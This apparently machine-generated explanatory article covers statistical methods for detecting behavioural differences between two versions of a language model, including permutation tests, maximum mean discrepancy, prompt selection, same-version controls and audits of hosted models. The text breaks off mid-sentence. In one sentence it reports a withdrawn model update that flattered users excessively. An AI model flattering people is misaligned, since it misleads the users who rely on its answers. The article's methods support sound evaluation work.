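# Testing whether two versions of an AI model behave differently when the kind of change is unknown

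## What it means for a model version to have changed

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies that offer such models constantly revise them by retraining them, compressing them to save computing, moving them to other servers or rewriting the instructions they run under. Any of these steps can alter how a model behaves, including in ways nobody intended. Testing for such changes draws on statistics, the psychology of perception and the evaluation of AI systems. It is hardest when the tester does not know what kind of change to look for.

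A version is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the serving settings under which it runs. One product name can cover several versions. In August 2026 OpenAI was running two versions each of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, a new one in ChatGPT and an older one in its coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month of release. A new version can also appear under the same name without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes users' complaints in early 2026 that the coding tool Claude Code had become worse to three such changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt asking for brevity.

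### Why one version gives many answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

An unchanged model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces changed answers to moments when two tokens are almost tied and a last-digit difference changes which one is chosen. Everything after that token can then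 differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the same Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the engineers used software that kept the order of addition the same regardless of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower. People who use a hosted model cannot install such software on the provider's machines.

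These figures show that asking both versions the same question once and checking whether the answers match is not a reliable test for change. The most common of the 80 texts turned up 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. A tester who treated any mismatch as a change would therefore report a change in more than 90% of comparisons between identical versions. Comparing only the birthplace can miss a real change. If a later version wrote "New York City" in 300 runs of 1,000 instead of 8, single answers from the two versions would still agree about 70% of the time.

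What a change alters, then, is the output distribution: the probabilities with which a version gives each possible response to a prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put this formally. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the old version gives response y to prompt x, let Q(y | x) be the same for the new version, and let π(x) be the frequency with which prompt x comes up in the prompt set, the collection of inputs that both versions receive. The versions are the same, for the purposes of the test, if

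π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every prompt x and response y,

and different if the equality fails anywhere. A prompt outside the set has π(x) = 0, and both sides vanish whatever the versions would have written. Two versions can therefore pass as equal on one prompt set and differ wildly on another.

### Three questions that need different tests

A two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, can check whether the two output distributions differ at all. It can detect very slight changes. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model, one of Meta's openly available models, a little further on computer code, then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. They could detect the extra training more often than not after 42 training steps, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code. A positive result does not show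 whether any reader would notice a difference.

Whether a judge can notice a change depends on who is judging and how much they see. The usual method is a blinded comparison, in which a person or another model reads responses without knowing which version wrote them. A judge may miss a real change that shows only across many responses. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a large set of real user prompts and found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of a later preview's. Someone who read one answer from each version would usually have seen no table in either.

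Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models. It involves describing each difference in words, such as "the preview uses more tables", and checking that the description holds on new prompts. A two-sample test can provide strong evidence that two versions differ without identifying how, and a judge who reliably picks out the new version may be unable to explain how they do it. A fluent description of a difference is also of little use until somebody has shown that the difference exists.

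### Why a targeted evaluation can miss the change

Most tests of language models are targeted evaluations, which measure one behaviour or ability chosen in advance, such as toxicity or arithmetic. In *Position*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) define change in a way that suits these evaluations. They choose a behaviour and a metric for it, and call a change a behavioural shift if the metric moves by more than a set threshold. In their example, a medical chatbot advises people in urgent need to seek immediate help 90% of the time before an intervention and 20% after. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, that is a shift, but an earlier move from 80% to 90% is not. The definition is clear and practical, but someone has to choose the behaviour first. An open-ended test for any behavioural difference between two versions cannot rely on that choice.

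The most obvious way for a targeted evaluation to fail is to include no questions that test the behaviour that changed. Anthropic tested the brevity instruction for several weeks before adding it to Claude Code and saw no drop in the evaluations it ran. A 3% drop appeared in one evaluation only later, when Anthropic ran a broader set while removing system prompt lines one at a time.

Averaging can also hide a change that individual questions detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on harmful advice and scored them on seven aspects of safe behaviour. The scores for self-interest and acceptance of human oversight changed, but the overall score stayed the same. Many benchmarks also run at temperature zero and ask for short answers. Gao and colleagues point out that this checks only the most probable response, while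 users mostly receive random draws from the whole distribution and often want long texts.

### The statistics in one small example

Suppose a tester sends one prompt four times to each version and counts the words in each response.

| Version | Response lengths in words | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 210, 230, 250, 280 | 242.5 |
| New | 180, 190, 200, 220 | 197.5 |

The new version's responses are 45 words shorter on average. Each version's responses vary from run to run, so the gap could be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same output distribution and the gap arose by chance.

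A permutation test measures how surprising the data would be if that assumption were true. If the versions are the same, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of splitting the eight lengths into two groups of four were equally likely. The tester calculates the gap between the means for each split and counts the splits where it is at least 45 words in either direction. Four qualify here, namely the actual split, the one that swaps 210 and 220, and the same two splits with the labels reversed. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or about 0.057. Real tests have far too many splits to list (16 responses allow 12,870), so a computer tries a few thousand random shuffles instead.

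By convention, a tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. This keeps the false positive rate, which is how often a test reports a change when the two versions are the same, to at most 5%. The p-value in the example is just above 0.05. This is not evidence that the versions are the same, because a test with only four responses from each has little power, which is the probability of detecting a change of a given size when there is one. With three responses from each version, there would be only 20 splits. Even if every old response were longer than every new one, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, so the test could never report a change, however large. Collecting more responses raises the power, as does measuring something that the change affects strongly.

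A p-value is a poor measure of how big a difference is, since even a trivial difference will yield a tiny p-value if the sample is large enough. One measure of size is the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the old response is longer in 15 of the 16 pairs of one old and one new response, all but the pair of 210 and 220, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. The AUC measures only what the score captures. A new version that wrote half its responses much shorter than before and half much longer could have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on length despite the large change.

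### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known attempt to answer the question for a commercial model came in July 2023, amid complaints that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5, which OpenAI kept available to programmers. In the result that made headlines, the paper's first version reported that GPT-4 could tell whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

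Every number in that test was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". In their interpretation, neither version was checking the numbers, and only the default guess had changed. Because the original test contained only primes, that change looked like a collapse in accuracy. They distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, a further round of training that takes relatively little compute. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence of lost capability.

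In their later text, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites and reported that accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version did call almost every number composite, but the March figure is hard to explain as pure guessing. Part of the explanation may be that the two groups used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, many of which end in an even digit or a 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30.

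A second arithmetic task in the later text is more informative because its answer is a count, not a yes or no. It asks how many "happy" numbers lie in an interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1). When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version had stopped writing out the steps, and the average response shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10. The lower score therefore looks much more like a result of skipping the steps than a loss of arithmetic ability.

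The coding result has a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that display properly in a chat window but aren't valid Python. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version passed on 70% of the problems, while the March version stayed at 52%.

The critics were right about capability, at least on these tasks, but they did not dispute that behaviour had changed, and they thought the change could hurt users as badly as a loss of capability would. Software that feeds a model's code straight into another program breaks when the formatting marks appear, even if the model is as capable as before. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models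 were getting better or worse in general.

Two other results from the study have held up better than the prime number result. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of survey questions between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version against itself, and the answers differed in 2.8% of cases for March and 7.0% for June. This same-version control shows how much difference chance alone produces, and the rates are low enough to make the 27% believable as a real change between versions. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by only 0.8 points while 27.9% of its answers changed. Newly right answers nearly cancelled out newly wrong ones, so anyone looking only at the score would have concluded that little had changed.

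### Who needs such tests

Developers need these tests before release, because a change made for one purpose tends to bring others. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. On October 29, 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna to make its answers shorter and less ingratiating. The new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of the company's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI caught this side effect because it already had measures for factual error.

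People who build on hosted models usually learn of a change when something breaks or the answers start to seem worse. An impression that answers are worse is weak evidence that the model has changed. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the Claude Code complaints from normal variation in user feedback. People's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) documents that voters on the comparison site Chatbot Arena judged unchanged models more harshly month after month.

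Outside auditors have the least information, since they often see only the text a model returns, but that can be enough to detect a difference. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models as served by nine commercial providers, comparing 31 combinations of model and provider with the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the 31 combinations had a different output distribution from the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

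## Choosing the prompts and setting up the controls

The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the statistics. Testers take prompts from real user conversations, their own tasks, published question banks, or roughly random text.

### What different prompts bring out

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares three modified models with their originals on three published prompt banks. Persona contains statements about values and personality, and each prompt asks whether the model would say the same. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BOLD gives the opening words of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. The researchers sorted each bank into groups of related prompts. For each group, one language model described how the two versions' responses differed,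 and a second model tried to use that description to tell which version had written other responses from the group. The table shows how many descriptions passed this check, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Persona (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Direct edits to ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
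| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A tester who used only the persona statements would have missed the side effects of the Harry Potter training. On BOLD, the retrained model more often left blanks or got facts wrong on subjects unrelated to the books. The effect was mild, with an AUC of at most 0.64.

The form of the question also affects which differences appear. When Pope and colleagues measured only the probability of a "yes" or "no" answer to each persona statement, editing ten facts in the model changed that probability by about 0.015 on average. But when the edited model wrote free text, it turned many ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales.

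Prompts on almost any subject can reveal a broad change, but detecting a narrow one takes prompts close to its subject. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to play 36 different characters and tried to identify each one from prompts on the other 35 characters' themes. On average, they could identify a character from 65% of these off-topic themes. The figure was 88% for a character who wanted to influence the world and 46% for a supporter of gun rights.

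Real conversations represent what people ask, so a behaviour that appears in 2% of responses to a random sample of them probably appears in about 2% of similar use. Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and warn that such a sample can miss differences confined to a specialised field. Their sample also failed to reveal that a model had been trained to assume the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave that assumption much chance to appear.

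A company can fill part of that gap with its own tasks. If it uses a model to summarise medical notes, a few hundred past notes will test that use far more thoroughly than WildChat can, but they won't show how the model now handles legal questions or poetry.

Random text suits a tester who only wants to know whether anything has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and looked at the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Retraining usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift these probabilities even on a meaningless prompt. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about 0.01. The method needs token probabilities, which many providers withhold, and it doesn't show what a user would notice.

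A broad test therefore needs prompts from several sources, and the tester should keep the results from each source separate. If Pope and colleagues had pooled their three banks, they would have found about 11 differences in 200 groups for the Harry Potter training, and they would not have seen that the differences were concentrated in BOLD.

### How many prompts a rare behaviour needs

Suppose the new version behaves differently on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the tester draws prompts at random from real use. Each prompt has a 0.999 probability of missing the change, so n prompts all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 500 prompts this is 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance that the set contains at least one prompt that shows the change. For a 95% chance, 0.999ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3,000 prompts. As a rule of thumb, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the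 frequency of the changed behaviour.

Even this is optimistic, because a version may not show the behaviour every time. If it shows the behaviour in 30% of its responses to such a prompt, a tester who collects one response per prompt needs about 10,000 prompts. With ten responses per prompt, the tester would need only about 3,100 prompts but would have to collect 31,000 responses.

Seeing the new version misbehave once is also weak evidence of a change, since the old version might have done the same on another run. If the versions were identical, then on each prompt where only one of them misbehaved, it would be equally likely to be either version. If the new version is the one that misbehaves on all five such prompts, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. With six such prompts, it is 0.03. The set needs about 10,500 prompts to have a 95% chance of including six that reveal the difference,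 even if the new version misbehaves on those prompts every time and the old one never does.

The practical remedy is to choose prompts that are more likely to show the behaviour. A change that affects 1 prompt in 1,000 overall might affect 1 in 20 about medication, and 59 prompts on that subject would give a 95% chance of including at least one that is affected. But testers have to guess the subject first. Some leave the search to AI agents that write their own prompts.

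### More prompts or more responses to each

A tester who can afford 1,000 responses from each version could send 1,000 prompts once or 100 prompts ten times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that helps with the choice. Suppose each response scores 0 or 1, for instance for whether it contains a table. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the average score (a measure of how much chance moves it) is

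(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance of the expected score from prompt to prompt and W is the average variance among responses to the same prompt. In Miller's example, the expected scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Going from one response per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and six responses cut it by five-ninths. No number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because V remains.

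With those values, sending 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error (the typical chance error in an average) of 1.6 percentage points, while sending 100 prompts ten times each gives 3.2. New prompts always give a more precise average than repeated ones when the total number of responses is fixed.

Repeats are worthwhile when prompts are scarce, and they help more in comparing two versions than this example suggests. A prompt that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one, so pairing the scores, by subtracting the old version's from the new version's on each prompt, removes much of V. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Pairing reduced this to 8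 points, and pairing with many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tasks with right and wrong answers, so the gain for tone or style may be different.

Tests that compare the whole output distribution on each prompt also need several responses per prompt, because one response gives very little information about a distribution. Gao and colleagues used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with about ten responses to each. They repeated their experiments with ten different sets of fragments to check that the results did not depend on which fragments they chose.

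### Why the prompt is the unit

Ten responses to one prompt share whatever is peculiar to that prompt, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how a version behaves in general. In the example above, treating ten responses to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure. Miller shows the same problem in real benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

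The solution is to calculate one average per prompt, or per group of related prompts, and treat those averages as the data. With a small prompt set, this leaves few data points, which makes the standard formulas for error bars unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using these formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A permutation test does not need those formulas if the tester shuffles the version labels separately within each prompt. It can show that the versions differ on the prompts in the set, but not, by itself, that they would differ on other prompts. In Wang's example, two models each answer a given question the same way every time, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the order could easily reverse on another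 100, because the number right typically varies by about 5 from one set of questions to the next.

Some methods learn a difference from part of the data, by training a classifier or having a model write a description, and check it on the rest. With these methods, the tester should split the data by prompt. TruthfulQA is small, so Pope and colleagues collected 20 to 100 responses to each question, and they kept all the responses to a question on the same side of the split. If responses to the question about eating watermelon seeds appeared on both sides, a description such as "the new version warns about choking on seeds" could pass the check without applying to any other prompt. Translations and rewordings of a prompt should also be kept on the same side as the original.

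### Settings to hold fixed

Both versions should receive the same prompts under the same conditions, apart from the change under test. These conditions include the temperature and any other rule that limits which tokens the software may draw. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise unless users also run the model that way. In a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, temperature zero rounds every probability to 0 or 1. That removes W but triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance with one response per prompt does not change.

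Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't remove the effects of hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in the type and number of chips and in batch size. On problems from a mathematics competition, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Both fell to zero when the computers used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which are less precise. The accuracy of the two models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Updates to drivers and software libraries can also change the results, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help users track such changes.

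People who run a model themselves can keep the chips, number format and batch size constant. People testing a hosted model can at best send requests to both versions in random order over the same period, so that the state of the servers affects both alike. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the token probabilities kept fluctuating around their averages. If the provider is about to withdraw the old version, it makes sense to collect its responses over several days.

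A tester who wants to isolate changes in the weights has to hold the system prompt fixed, which is impossible if the provider adds a hidden one. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five models without changing their weights, and the test designed by Gao and colleagues reported a change in 67% of cases. Wang and colleagues count these as false accusations because they want to know whether a provider has secretly swapped the model. For a customer whose product now behaves differently, however, a new system prompt is a real change.

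The limit on response length can also affect what the test detects. Gao and colleagues cut responses off at 50 tokens, Pope and colleagues at 112, and Kempf and colleagues at 1,024. Kempf's group found a retrained model whose responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. A 50-token limit would have hidden nearly all of that difference.

### Running the same-version control

Chen and colleagues' same-version control compared each ChatGPT version with itself. A full control has six steps.

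1. Fix the prompts, the settings, the number of responses and the test before looking at any results.
2. Collect two separate batches of responses from the old version, each as large as the batch from the new version, and mix the requests for all three batches in random order.
3. Compare the two old batches exactly as if one came from the new version, with the same processing and the same judge.
4. Repeat this many times, and record how often the test reports a difference and how large the gaps are.
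5. Do the same with the new version, whose responses may vary more or less than the old one's.
6. Compare the gap between old and new with the gaps in the controls.

Repeating the control matters because a test with a false positive rate of 20% would pass a single control four times in five. Wang and colleagues ran one control for each of 36 models. Their own test and that of Gao and colleagues gave no false positives, while a third test gave two. By the same arithmetic as for rare behaviour, none in 36 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 8%. Two in 36 is close to the 5% that the test allows by design.

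Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 controls per model, each time drawing 10 responses for each side from a pool of 10,000. To build the pool, they mixed their test prompts with ordinary user requests so that the batches would vary as they do on a busy server. Reusing a pool avoids having to generate new responses for each control, but if all the responses come from one afternoon on one machine, the controls will not include the variation between days or machines.

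If a control shows a difference, it may be due to chance, which the analyst can check by collecting fresh responses. If the difference recurs, something other than the version is causing it. The analyst may have counted responses to one prompt as independent, or collected the two batches on different days. The provider may be trying out a second version under the same name. Judges can also favour whichever response they read first, which is why Kempf and colleagues swapped the order at random half the time.

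Until the tester finds the cause, the main result is hard to interpret. Suppose a judge tells the two old batches apart 60% of the time, against 50% by chance, and tells old from new 62% of the time. The procedure then accounts for most of the judge's above-chance accuracy in telling old from new. If the cause is in the provider's servers and the tester cannot remove it, only a gap clearly larger than those in the controls counts as evidence of a change.

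The opposite check is to plant a known change, such as an extra line in the system prompt, and see whether the test detects it. The 36 characters that Pope and colleagues gave to Gemini served this purpose. If a test misses a planted change large enough to matter, then finding no difference between the real versions is only weak evidence that they behave the same.

### Conversations and tool use

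Testing only single replies misses behaviour that develops over a conversation. The Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning could not have shown up in a first reply, because there was nothing yet to delete.

Conversations are harder to compare because the two versions' first replies differ, and a sensible user would respond to them differently. Testers can give both versions the same conversation history and compare only the next reply. The inputs then match, but the history contains replies that one or both versions would never have written. Alternatively, a person or another model can play the user. This produces more natural conversations, but variation in the user's replies adds noise, so the same-version control has to include the user too. In both cases, the turns of a conversation depend on one another, so the whole conversation counts as one observation.

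Many models also use tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, by sending them structured commands. AgentProv tests which tool a model prefers. Each of its 20 scenarios gives the model a neutral request, such as to schedule a meeting, and several tools that could fulfill it. Wang and colleagues sent each scenario 50 times. They gave the tools descriptions of similar length and listed the tools in a new random order each time, so that a habit of choosing the first or most detailed one would not distort the counts. They recorded which tool the model called, or whether it called none or produced a malformed command, and compared the shares of these outcomes with a permutation test that shuffled labels within each scenario.

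The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, as did two tests based on text. It did better than those tests when Wang and colleagues added system prompts, reporting a change in only 7% of cases. The 630 pairs were made up of separate models, so the result does not show that the test would catch a small update to a single model. The test also covers only one choice of tool. Two versions that start a task in the same way may still differ in how they recover from an error or when they stop, and detecting this requires running complete tasks many times.

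## Statistical tests on whole responses

Comparing response lengths, as in the earlier example, works only if the change affects length. Tests on whole responses usually start by measuring how similar the responses are. If the two versions are the same, a response from the old version should be as similar, on average, to a response from the new version as to another response from the old version.

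### Model Equality Testing step by step

Gao and colleagues built Model Equality Testing on this idea. The null hypothesis is, as before, that the two versions have the same output distribution on every prompt in the set. The tester sends each prompt to both versions several times and chooses a kernel, a function that takes two responses and returns a number for how similar they are. The next step is to estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two output distributions:

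MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)].

Here k is the kernel, y and y′ are two separate old responses to the same prompt, z and z′ are two new ones, and E is the average over random draws. If the versions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. With several prompts, the tester averages the result across them. A permutation test then turns the MMD into a p-value.

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, and the MMD is the squared distance between the old version's average features and the new version's. Two versions with the same average features have an MMD of 0, however much they differ in other ways. Gao and colleagues compared three kernels:

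- The one-hot kernel returns 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The all-substrings kernel counts every run of tokens that two responses share. If each letter is a token, abcd and xbcd share six: b, c, d, bc, cd and bcd.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. For abcd and xbcd, the count is three.

With the one-hot and all-substrings kernels, the MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so a large enough sample will reveal any difference on the chosen prompts. The Hamming kernel can miss a difference because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the old version answers a question with "Yes, safe" or "No, dangerous" with equal probability, and the new version answers "Yes, dangerous" or "No, safe" with equal probability. Each word is as common in each position as before, so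 the Hamming MMD is 0.

In small samples, however, the guarantee helps little, because two long responses are almost never identical and the one-hot kernel returns 0 for nearly every pair. In one comparison on Wikipedia prompts, it detected a model's compression to 4 bits per weight in 5% of trials, which is no better than chance, while the Hamming kernel detected it in 93%. On programming problems, where identical answers are probably more common, the one-hot kernel's detection rate was 77%. The all-substrings kernel was so slow that Gao and colleagues ran 20 simulations with it instead of 100.

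### A small example by hand

Suppose the old version gives the responses abcd, abce and abcd to one prompt, and the new version gives abcd, xbcd and xbce. Let the kernel be the Hamming count (the number of positions where two responses match) divided by four.

| Pairs | Similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.833 |
| New with new | 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Old with new | nine pairs, adding up to 6.5 | 0.722 |

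The estimated MMD is 0.833 + 0.667 − 2 × 0.722, or about 0.056. With the one-hot kernel, the same data give −0.11, which is no sign of a difference. The true MMD is never negative, but an estimate can be, because it leaves out the comparison of each response with itself.

There are ten ways to divide six responses into two groups of three, if swapping the groups does not count as a new division. Seven of the ten give an MMD of at least 0.056, so the p-value is 0.7. The lowest possible p-value is 1/10, so three responses per version on a single prompt can never give a significant result.

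Gao and colleagues mostly found the p-value a different way, which works if you can run the old version freely. They drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the old version and recorded the MMD of each pair, which is equivalent to running the same-version control 1,000 times. When they repeated some of the experiments with shuffled labels, the power was similar.

### Which changes the test detected

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues compared five models with altered copies of themselves, using about ten responses to each of the 25 Wikipedia fragments. Some copies stored their weights in fewer bits, and others watermarked their output by slightly biasing the choice of tokens so that the provider could recognise the text later. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, but its power varied widely between models. The table shows some of the results, including those for Gemma-2 9B, which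 comes from a follow-up experiment.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test was weak at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights (fp16). Its power rose only slowly as Gao and colleagues added responses, although other tests could detect the switch every time with a large enough sample. They concluded that the Hamming kernel does not capture how the two formats differ.

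Power also depended on the prompts. In one set of trials, the test detected 8-bit weights 11% of the time with English fragments and 100% of the time with French ones.

The test also detected extra training on Wikipedia text, and its power rose sooner than it had for training on computer code. Because the test detected both kinds of training from Wikipedia prompts, Gao and colleagues conclude that the effects of full retraining are hard to confine to one kind of text.

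Hosted models usually return text rather than tokens, so an outside tester has to compare characters. This is harder, partly because one longer word shifts the position of every later character. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters instead of tokens reduced the test's power to detect 4-bit weights from 93% to 38%, though collecting 50 responses per prompt raised it to nearly 100%. On a later benchmark of very small changes, Model Equality Testing was less sensitive than a cheaper test designed for monitoring.

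### The audit of hosted Llama models

Gao and colleagues audited 31 hosted Llama models in the summer of 2024. To avoid accusing a provider merely for using 16-bit weights, they compared each hosted model with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights and counted a difference only if the hosted model differed from both. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged a model only if it failed at least half the time. They flagged 11 models: all four served by Perplexity, all four served by Amazon Bedrock, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks AI's.

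Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which is a different company's model. Perplexity's responses also seemed to vary less. In one example, all three of its continuations gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the three from Meta's weights gave 1981, 1990 and no year.

The other 20 models did not necessarily match Meta's weights. When Gao and colleagues tested their own 8-bit copies the same way, the procedure flagged the two larger models in at least 92% of trials, but Llama-3 8B in none and Llama-3.1 8B in 12%. A provider could therefore have compressed one of the small models without being flagged. A flag could result from compression, a different temperature or a hidden system prompt.

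### Measuring features of the text

Another approach, which takes less computation, reduces each response to a few numbers. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked five older OpenAI models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. The researchers measured features such as word count, reading ease, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and compared each feature between models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

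For each value, this test compares the share of texts in each set that are at or below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. In the earlier example of response lengths, three of the four new responses had 200 words or fewer and none of the old ones did, so the largest gap is 0.75. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can detect a new version that makes half its responses shorter and half longer, which a comparison of averages would miss.

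Dima and colleagues then mixed texts from two models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared mixtures whose proportions differed slightly. The table shows how often the test detected the difference with 22,000 texts in each mixture.

| Feature | 10-point difference | 3-point difference | 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Emotional tone (VADER score) | 100% | 97% | 0% |
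| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD score) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of long words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reading ease | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Word count did best at least partly because the successor's texts were about 2.7 times as long. It could not detect an update that changed the content of the answers but not their length. A test that allows 5% false positives should report a difference about 5% of the time even when there is none, so long runs of 0% suggest that the two mixtures shared many texts. Two freshly collected samples would probably give less clear-cut results.

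Such features can reveal differences that are hard to see by reading the responses. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to its system prompt telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". The sample reviews they print look much alike, but the average score for emotional tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A line about being the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test detected both changes easily. Someone testing only whether the second line made the reviews more cheerful would have missed its effect.

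A tester who can run the old version and read its token probabilities can also compare responses by how typical they are of that version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) scores each response using the old version's rankings of its tokens. For each prompt, the tester ranks one new response among several old ones by score. If the versions are the same, every place in the order is equally likely, and a standard test checks whether the places are spread evenly. The test would miss new responses that differ from the old ones but are just as typical.

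### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. With embeddings, a tester can measure how far apart two responses are without comparing them token by token. The energy distance between two versions is

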